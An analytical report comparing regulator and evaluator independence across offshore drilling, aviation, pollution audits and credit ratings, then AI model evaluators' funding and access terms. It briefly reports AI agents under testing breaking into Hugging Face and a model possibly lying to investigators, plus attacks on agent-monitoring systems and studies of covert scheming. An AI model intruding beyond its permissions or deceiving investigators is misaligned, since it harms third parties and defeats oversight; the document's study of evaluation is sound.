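On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the US Interior Department announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. Ken Salazar, then Interior Secretary, said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). By October 2011 the department had divided the agency's work among a bureau that sold leases, another that enforced safety rules, and an office that collected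 the money.

The national Oil Spill Commission agreed with this diagnosis, writing in its *Final Report* (2011) that the agency had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission also found that the agency lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules. It called the first stage of the reorganisation a "significant improvement" but said it did not address deeper problems.

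Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail*, disagrees with much of this and argues that giving a regulator competing missions can sometimes be better than separating them. Much of the detailed evidence is in the doctoral thesis that preceded the book, Carrigan (2012), also titled *Structured to Fail*.

The thesis first disputes the idea that collecting money corrupted the safety work. The revenue and safety staff barely worked together. The revenue staff, mostly tax and business specialists, were in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors were mainly in Louisiana. Their computer systems were so poorly connected that the revenue staff had trouble getting the production data they needed. If the agency had sacrificed safety to revenue, the revenue side should have been doing well, but it drew most of the criticism. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports on revenue collection,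 7 on offshore management and 8 on both.

A 2008 scandal involved a small group on the revenue side. Investigators found that staff in the group had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. After the spill, people cited this as evidence that the safety regulator was too close to the industry, although the group had no part in inspecting rigs.

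This is good evidence against the simple explanation that royalties crowded out inspections, but weaker evidence that the safety work was sound, because few people criticise a neglected safety programme before an accident. Between 1982 and 1995, agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 they testified at only one, which was mostly about drilling on land. Under Biber's theory, agencies neglect whatever their political overseers don't measure, so a pattern like this would lead to trouble even though the two groups worked in different states.

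Carrigan does not clear the agency of blame. The other conflict, between leasing and safety, is harder to dismiss. The people who did these two jobs worked closely together by design. After the spill, some current and former staff scientists told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks.

Carrigan thinks the pressure behind such behaviour came mostly from elected politicians. A 1995 law waived royalties on some deep-water leases, which set off a rush to drill before the technology to do so safely existed. Later laws and presidents encouraged more drilling, and President Obama announced an expansion of offshore exploration three weeks before the explosion. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post from Middlebury College, similarly argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped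 up permits.

If that is right, splitting the agency would not have removed the pressure, because all three successors still answered to the same Interior Secretary. They also kept working much as before. In July 2012, about nine months after the final split, Congress's auditors reported that the leasing and safety bureaus shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans. A senior official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to colleagues in the other bureau. The planners of the split had identified 49 points at which the two bureaus depended on each other and took care to preserve those connections. Carrigan calls the reform largely symbolic, but nine months is early to judge it, because separate budgets and heads may matter only once the two bureaus seriously disagree.

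Any effect of the split on safety would be hard to detect because, in the same period, the government also suspended deep-water drilling, required more testing of the equipment that stops blowouts, and made companies adopt formal safety management systems with independent audits.

### Boeing's employees acting for the FAA

The FAA writes the safety standards for aircraft and issues the certificates. It doesn't have the staff to check every part of every design, so it authorises manufacturers to have some of their own employees do the checking on its behalf. These people legally work for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers.

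The 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157. A House of Representatives committee investigated for 18 months. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the causes the committee identified included production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment at Boeing, and "conflicted representation", in which employees had to serve both Boeing and the FAA.

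The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* gives evidence that this position affected the delegated employees. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when certification of the MAX was well under way, 39% of the delegated employees who answered perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, and the committee concluded that the company played down how new the system was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, as Good Morning America reported. A company that controls what information the regulator receives can do this no matter who employs the testers.

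The FAA also made mistakes. Its managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, as describing "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." In December 2019, FAA administrator Stephen Dickson told the committee that the certification system was not broken, though he conceded that it could improve.

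A legal conflict between promoting and regulating aviation is a poor explanation here, because Congress had voted in 1996 to end the FAA's "dual mandate" to do both. In later years Congress itself encouraged the agency to rely on manufacturers. A law approved on 5 October 2018, less than a month before the first crash, required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions it had agreed to hand over, subject to exceptions. That law came too late to affect the MAX's certificate, but it shows that Congress was leaning toward more delegation.

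Congress removed the "delegate fully" instruction in December 2020, according to the amendment notes in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code. It did so in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegation but limits which findings the FAA may delegate. The FAA must now approve each delegated employee directly and assign its own safety advisers to them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. Manufacturers may not put undue pressure on these employees or give them other work that conflicts with their certification duties, and the US Code requires the FAA to keep looking for such interference and reduce it.

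The Act also ordered an expert review of the arrangement. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members through their pay or furlough ranking. Testers can still feel pressure from managers who control their pay, even when the law forbids it.

In the US, advanced AI has even less separation than aviation, because no public agency approves an AI developer's own testers or protects them from their managers the way the FAA is now supposed to in aviation.

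### Writing the rules and testing against them

None of these disasters led legislators to separate rule-writing from testing, and some legislators deliberately kept the two together. The 1974 nuclear Act made the NRC responsible for licensing, safety reviews, testing of safety systems and research to confirm licensing decisions. The offshore safety bureau both writes drilling rules and inspects rigs. Japan moved its technical inspectors into the body that writes its nuclear standards.

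In the Deepwater Horizon case, a body outside the government set standards, but it was not independent. The offshore agency had long worked on standards with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The institute's recommended practice on managing safety risks came out of their collaboration in the early 1990s. The agency began drafting rules based on it in 2006, but the government made it mandatory only in October 2010, after the spill. Although separate bodies wrote the standard and inspected the rigs, the industry still had a large influence over the standard's content and the delay in making it mandatory.

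The same could happen in AI if a trade association took over standard-writing from a government institute. None of the four cases includes a truly independent standard-setter, so they provide no evidence about how one would work. Aviation does separate accident investigation from both the FAA and the manufacturers, by assigning it to the National Transportation Safety Board.

### Do regulators with several goals do worse?

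Studying only disasters can mislead us about their causes. Suppose that 30 of 40 regulators have a second job, and that one in ten regulators suffers a disaster, both among those with a second job and among those without. Then 3 of the 4 disasters happen under regulators with a second job. Someone who studied only the disasters might blame the second job, although it made no difference in this invented example.

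Disasters are also too rare to show quickly whether a reform worked. Offshore operations under federal control spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, less than a third of what they had spilled in the ten years before that. Then a single well spilled about 40 times that 35-year total in three months. A quiet decade after a reorganisation is therefore weak evidence that it worked. An inquiry with access to documents can trace how a particular conflict affected particular people, as the Boeing survey partly does, but it can't show how often the same conflict does no harm elsewhere.

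Carrigan's thesis avoids the selection problem by comparing 144 US federal agencies, whether or not anything had gone wrong at them. The White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, partly on whether it met its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 of these programmes to their agencies and gave each agency a score out of 100, the average of its programmes' ratings weighted by funding.

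| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another mission | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed missions scored about 9 points below all the others combined. If the two groups performed equally, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its department. These results give the critics some support, as Carrigan acknowledges.

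Within the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the other programmes 48.2, so both did badly. This doesn't fit the usual explanation, in which the other mission takes over and safety suffers. Carrigan also looked at whether employees were confused about their agency's aims. In a government survey, 29% of staff in the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to its goals, against 32% in other agencies. This difference accounted for only part of the performance gap between the two groups.

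The ratings have weaknesses. The Bush administration produced them, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored much better. An agency about as conservative as the Interior Department scored about 11 points higher than one about as liberal as the Labor Department, a gap larger than the penalty for mixed missions. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. An agency with modest goals can also score well by meeting them, so the ratings don't measure safety. Nor can a comparison like this show whether mixing missions makes an agency worse or whether legislators tend to give extra missions to agencies whose work is already difficult.

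Carrigan's case for sometimes combining missions depends on how much the work overlaps. When two jobs need the same information, splitting them can do more harm than the conflict between them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is one example. After the financial crisis, critics wanted to stop it from supervising banks, because it might go easy on them to hide its own mistakes in monetary policy. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and others replied that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set policy and to lend in an emergency. In 2010 Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chairman to oversee it, but moved consumer protection into a new bureau with its own head.

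The overlap between writing AI standards and running tests is probably at least as large, since testers learn where a standard fails. Carrigan's figures aren't evidence against combining those two jobs either. Carrigan classed an agency as mixed only if it had a programme with a purpose separate from regulating, and testing models against a standard serves the same purpose as writing it. An AI institute that did both would therefore belong with the pure regulators, if it had enough power to count as a regulator. An institute also told to help the AI industry grow would belong with the mixed ones.

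## Who pays and chooses the evaluator, and how does that change the findings?

Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and some of them reported undue pressure, but nobody knows what they would have found if someone else had paid them. To learn that, a researcher would have to change who pays and chooses the tester without changing what is tested. Four economists did roughly this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

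### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an outside firm, which measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could fine a plant, close it, or cut off its water and electricity. J-PAL's summary, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, reports that almost 10% of plants lost their utilities for some period in the year before members of J-PAL, a research network, ran an experiment on the audits. But by 2009 the auditors, the plants and the board all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

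*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. With the board's permission, the researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
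| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for one audit | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Yes, in the second year |

To check the auditors' accuracy, staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the auditors' pollution measurements with the same technology and procedures. They did this at a random subset of plants soon after the auditor's visit, and at every plant after the new rules had been in place for a year.

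Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles in the air), while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but only 19% belonged there. Careless measurement would have scattered readings on both sides of the limit, so this pattern suggests that auditors were choosing plausible numbers that would satisfy the client.

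Under the old rules, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more accurately at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from better auditors, and the result is evidence against the idea that honesty depends mostly on an auditor's character.

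The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, the board's main priority. It came from the dirtiest plants, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. Honest reports had this effect because a regulator was prepared to act on them. No regulator in the US or the UK has that kind of power over AI developers.

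The experiment shows that the new rules worked as a package, but not which of them mattered most, because the researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. The fee alone could explain part of the improvement. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so under the old rules an auditor who did one for the average fee lost 16,000 rupees. J-PAL infers that many auditors skipped some of the tests. Under the new rules, the same auditor made 5,000 rupees. A government that set up a central pool but kept fees below the cost of the work might see much less benefit.

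Gujarat made random assignment and double-checking part of its regular system in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the study. J-PAL thinks it is reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets after some adaptation. Similar results seem more likely where a second team can measure the same thing and get nearly the same answer. A chimney has a true level of emissions on a given day, so a second team can detect a false reading. In the invented trial of 40 novices, an honest second team could easily get a different result, and an evaluator who wanted to please a developer could do so through wording and emphasis without falsifying a number.

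### Bond ratings before and after the borrower paid

The effect of who pays is easier to isolate in financial markets. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Ratings are public, and many pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated "investment grade", so companies want good ratings to borrow cheaply.

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors rather than the borrowers whose bonds they rated. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds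 likely to bring in large fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where it had the strongest motive to do so.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds before and after the change in who paid S&P in 1974, a general change in the economy is an unlikely explanation for S&P's higher ratings. The comparison isolates the effect of the payer better than the Gujarat experiment does, since S&P kept its name, its methods and its main competitor. But the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

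### Does competition help?

Many policymakers have hoped that competition would keep rating agencies honest even if borrowers paid them. They expected that an agency that gave overly generous ratings would lose investors' trust, and a better rival would replace it. The head of the main trade body for US investment funds told a Senate committee that robust competition was the best way to protect the integrity of ratings.

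Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the rise of Fitch. Moody's and S&P had long dominated credit rating, but Fitch grew through mergers in 1997 and 2000 and became a serious third competitor. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare ratings from Moody's and S&P in industries where competition had increased a lot with their ratings in industries where it had hardly changed.

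Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was 2.2 where Fitch's share was high.

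Becker and Milbourn tried several ways to rule out the possibility that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were already getting worse, which would produce the same pattern even if competition had no effect. Fitch's share did not follow an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share, so defaults there were not simply harder to foresee. The results also held when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its share in 1995.

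Their preferred explanation is reputation. In June 2007 an analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". A good reputation brings in future business, but competition makes that business less profitable. The agency then has less to lose by giving a lenient rating today, particularly since defaults are rare and may come years later. An AI evaluator is in a similar position, because a false pass may go unnoticed for years and a catastrophe might never happen.

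Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, later re-examined the same market and did not find the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence from other countries gives Becker and Milbourn some support. According to a summary of a global study by HKUST (2023), a Hong Kong university, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to those in other countries after US regulators recognised a Japanese rival and S&P's market power fell. The study links greater market power with stricter ratings.

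Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate, though. An agency suffers when a bond it rated highly defaults, but hardly anyone notices when a bond it rated poorly is repaid. A dominant agency that cares about its reputation may therefore rate bonds too harshly.

The effect of competition also seems to depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P's ratings of governments' debt rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The evidence also suggests that DBRS was relatively lenient, and that pressure from regulators made agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business. Together, the studies give little reason to expect competition to improve rating quality when the borrower pays, but they don't establish that it always reduces it.

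The rule for combining ratings also changes what a borrower can gain. Before July 2005, one important bond index classified a bond by the lower of its ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a single harsh agency could keep it out of the investment-grade category. After the index added Fitch, it used the middle of the three ratings, and a bond could qualify even if one agency rated it below investment grade. A government that asks for several evaluations of an AI model will also have to choose how to combine them.

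### Car owners and lenient garages

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Car owners pay for the test and choose the garage, and almost all of them want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state limits the price of a test, so a garage can't win customers by charging less, and leniency is one of the few other ways to attract them. This is a statistical association, and neighbourhoods with many garages might differ in other ways. But the loss of customers whose cars failed is strong evidence that the garages had a reason to be lenient.

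Reputation did not prevent this, because evaluators attracted business by being known for leniency. The people who breathe a car's exhaust don't choose the garage that tests it, and investors, who want accurate credit ratings, get ratings for free and don't choose the agency. Reputation can keep an evaluator honest if the people choosing it want an honest answer, or if a false pass is likely to be discovered and seriously harm the evaluator. The general public can't choose who tests an AI model, so reputation can keep AI evaluators honest only if the second condition holds.

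### When does honesty pay?

How strict that second condition is depends on the numbers, as in this invented example. An evaluator finds that a model fails the standard and can either report the failure or pass the model anyway. Reporting it carries a 50% chance of losing the developer's business, worth $5 million in future fees, so the expected loss is $2.5 million. A false pass, if caught, costs the evaluator a $10 million penalty. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, the expected penalty is *q* × $10 million. The evaluator is better off financially reporting the failure only if that exceeds $2.5 million, which means more than 25% of false passes must be caught.

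Back-checking one test in five, as in Gujarat, would not be enough by itself here, because it would catch a single false result at most 20% of the time. But an evaluator may have to distort several results to pass a model that should fail. If it distorts three, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being exposed by a back-check, the evaluator has about a 49% chance of being caught.

The 25% figure moves a lot when the assumptions change:

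- If a pool pays the fees and someone else assigns the evaluator, the chance of losing business over a bad report might drop to 10%. The expected loss falls to $0.5 million, and catching 5% of false passes is enough.
- If rivals are plentiful, the chance of losing the client might rise to 80%. Honesty then pays only if more than 40% of false passes come to light.
- If the penalty arrives ten years later and the evaluator discounts the future at 10% a year, $10 million is worth only about $3.9 million today, and the threshold rises to about 65%.
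- If the evaluator is small and could pay only $2 million before going bankrupt, a dishonest pass is the better bet even when discovery is certain.

The last case is the most troubling for AI, because many AI evaluators are small organisations that large fines would do little to discipline. Reducing what an evaluator loses by giving bad news would probably be more useful. The example also assumes that the evaluator cares only about money, which is unfair to most people in the field, and that it knows the model fails. When the evidence is ambiguous, a pass is harder to call false, so a penalty is less likely and the evaluator feels less discomfort about giving one.

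### How AI evaluators get their money

METR refuses money from developers and is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It also turns down donations from employees of leading developers. That rule is fairly new, since in 2025 its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

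METR has raised large sums despite the refusal. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme, which raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. CNBC (2026) compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in all of 2024. Commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the growth is large either way.

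METR does take what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. A token is a small chunk of text, and developers charge by the number a model reads and writes. The value of these free tokens emerged after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR helped investigate and took no payment from OpenAI.

The investigation nevertheless used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators had six days to make sense of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do much of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators said they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation"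 because it relied so heavily on AI.

The $400,000 was equal to only about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions, so METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, or used a competitor's model for a second reading. Paying would have avoided the gift, but METR would still have depended on OpenAI for the records of what OpenAI's agents did, which donors' money cannot buy.

By contrast, Anthropic pays directly for the evaluators embedded through its arrangement with Accenture, CNBC reported. They come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic said it was paying them itself because the work was important and urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

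Accenture's separate business of promoting Anthropic's tools may be a bigger financial tie than the fee, since a harsh evaluation could put that business at risk too. In the invented example, suppose the other business is worth $50 million to the evaluator's parent company and an adverse report carries a 10% chance of losing it. This raises the expected loss from an adverse report by $5 million, to $7.5 million, so honesty is now the more profitable choice only if someone catches more than 75% of false passes. Moving the evaluation fee into a pool would leave most of this incentive in place. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much the real relationship is worth, or whether Accenture separates the two teams well enough to keep it from affecting evaluations.

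Some evaluators also have investors to satisfy. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors expect revenue to grow, which gives a company more reason than a charity to worry about losing customers.

A developer can also pay for the test questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%, far above any earlier model. Epoch disclosed around then that OpenAI had funded the problem set and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this. Epoch said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from announcing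 this earlier, and accepted that it should have negotiated for more openness.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch withheld some of them from OpenAI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which it said could reflect differences in computing power and in the set of problems. So Epoch was willing to publish a number that its funder probably disliked. The more serious damage was to readers, who for several weeks after the problem set came out could not have known that OpenAI, whose models it would test, had paid for it.

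### What refusing payment leaves in place

In Gujarat, the researchers stopped plants from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them. METR's policy covers only payment, so a developer still chooses which evaluator tests a new model. An evaluator that never sees unreleased models will find it harder to attract donors and staff. If access is worth $5 million to a nonprofit, and an adverse report carries a 50% chance of losing it, the calculation in the invented example gives the same result, even though the developer pays no fee.

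Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators have told her they worry about losing access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recounts one saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This account is second-hand and anonymous, but METR disclosed the same worry when it wrote of its incentive to keep relations cordial.

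An evaluator that refuses developers' money still has to compete with them for staff. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, and that rising salaries there make this harder. Developers' salaries therefore affect whom an evaluator can afford to hire, and its staff know that they could earn more at a developer. Donors also have views of their own, and some may own shares in the companies under evaluation, which a rule about employees' donations doesn't address.

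Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to have punished METR for embarrassing findings, which gives some reason for optimism. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed parts of the company's risk reports in May, October and November. OpenAI let a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, run a similar exercise, and in October METR published the vulnerabilities they found.

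Developers can accept a list of vulnerabilities fairly easily, since they can fix them and take some credit for having invited the search. The harder test would be a report that a finished model is too dangerous to sell, published when a competitor is about to release its own. METR's public record contains plenty of criticism, but outsiders can't tell from it how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings had stopped a launch.

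## How do a developer's access terms shape what is tested?

A developer can influence an evaluation before it produces any findings. In the US and the UK, an outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the developer can attach terms. The developer sets how many days the evaluator has, which version of the model it tests, which questions it may investigate, which staff it may talk to and what it may publish. Afterwards, the developer can decline to invite the evaluator back without giving a reason.

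An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to ask for less access than it needs, even if it takes no money from the developer. Access terms would matter even if every evaluator asked for what it needed, because the developer can choose whom to invite. Suppose three evaluators could test a model for biological risk. One insists on 20 working days, another insists on ten, and the third accepts four. A developer in a hurry invites the third. No evaluator has softened a finding, but the public sees only four-day evaluations, and the stricter evaluators fall behind because they never work with the newest models.

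Evaluators also find less in a short test. Suppose a model gives usable help with a dangerous procedure once in every 2,000 attempts, and an evaluator can make 200 attempts a day. The evaluator has a 33% chance of seeing the failure in four days and an 86% chance in 20 days. Extra staff or computing power could fit the same number of attempts into fewer days, but they help much less with work that has to happen in sequence, such as following up a strange result or watching novices learn a laboratory technique.

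### The minimum conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1 is the evaluators' attempt to agree on the conditions they need. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it meets the main requirements, under five headings:

- Access and resources: SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one that the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if someone got round them. It discloses which versions it had, and if its access was too limited to judge a relevant risk, it says so in its public report.
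- Conflicts of interest: SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and no developer may control its research. It also discloses conflicts that don't involve funding.
- Analytic autonomy: SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.
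- Methods and results: SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and what it found. It also gives the length of its access and explains how any shortfall probably affected its judgement of the risk.
- Sensitive information: SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property. Developers may not use redactions to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

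An evaluator can refuse any contract that ties its fee to the result, but no equivalent rule protects its access, and a developer can make the next invitation depend on the result without writing anything down. Freedom to choose methods also matters less when the developer sets the time, since an evaluator given four days can choose only tests that fit into four days.

As SecureBio applies it, the standard deals with poor access mainly by requiring evaluators to disclose it. An evaluator given too little time must tell its readers, but it can still accept the work.

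### SecureBio's four days with Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, which is a quarter of the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days, spread over six calendar days.

SecureBio had also done a short evaluation before Astra. It had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is six weekdays at most. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for the whole period, as SecureBio asks. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions, which scored higher than all the human experts on tests of expert knowledge. Their results were strong but less conclusive on tests that required them to carry out tasks.

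Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects this to get worse.

In the biological weapons example, a four-day window rules out a randomised trial with novices unless the evaluator recruited and trained them beforehand. It leaves time for question sets and automated tasks that the evaluator has already built and tried on earlier models. The time limit therefore determines much of what the evaluator can look for, though SecureBio's experience doesn't mean that four days of testing is worthless.

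Giving evaluators more time would create another problem, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. An evaluator that starts a month early may be testing something different from what the public gets. To give SecureBio both 20 business days and a version close to the final one, OpenAI would have to stop changing the model about four weeks before release, while its competitors kept developing theirs. That delay is expensive for the developer, though a government that cared about the result might think it justified.

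SecureBio had reason to go ahead, since four days of specialist testing can reveal something that nobody else would have found, and a refusal would have left the public with only the company's own tests. But a developer can then tell customers and politicians that outside experts examined the model, and few of them will ask how long the testing lasted. If every evaluator refused such terms, developers would have to offer better ones or go without outside testing. An evaluator that refuses alone, however, gives up its access and probably changes nothing. AEF-1 could help evaluators refuse together, but only if its members treated the 20 days as a minimum.

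SecureBio's disclosure partly addresses the objection, since readers can give the findings less weight. SecureBio also says that, where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context.

### From testing a finished model to working inside the company

Evaluators can't answer some questions with only the finished model, however long they have it. An auditor of conventional software can usually read the code, but an AI model's workings are much harder to inspect, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that an evaluator's level of access shapes its entire method. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.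 Without the training data and the records of earlier tests, an evaluator can't tell whether the company trained the model to do well on that test.

According to TecnoAndroid, until recently companies brought in outside evaluators only shortly before release. They could not watch for deceptive behaviour during training or check how the company used the model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made this gap hard to ignore because the agents were not part of a product on sale.

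Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators and has since done so with Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September 2026, promising that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe what each organisation will do.

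| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour by a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and later OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
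| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Transluce looks for gaps and possible improvements |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

The four arrangements differ a lot in independence. METR can follow up whatever it finds in the training run, within limits it has agreed with OpenAI, while Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

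### What Apollo may see, ask and publish

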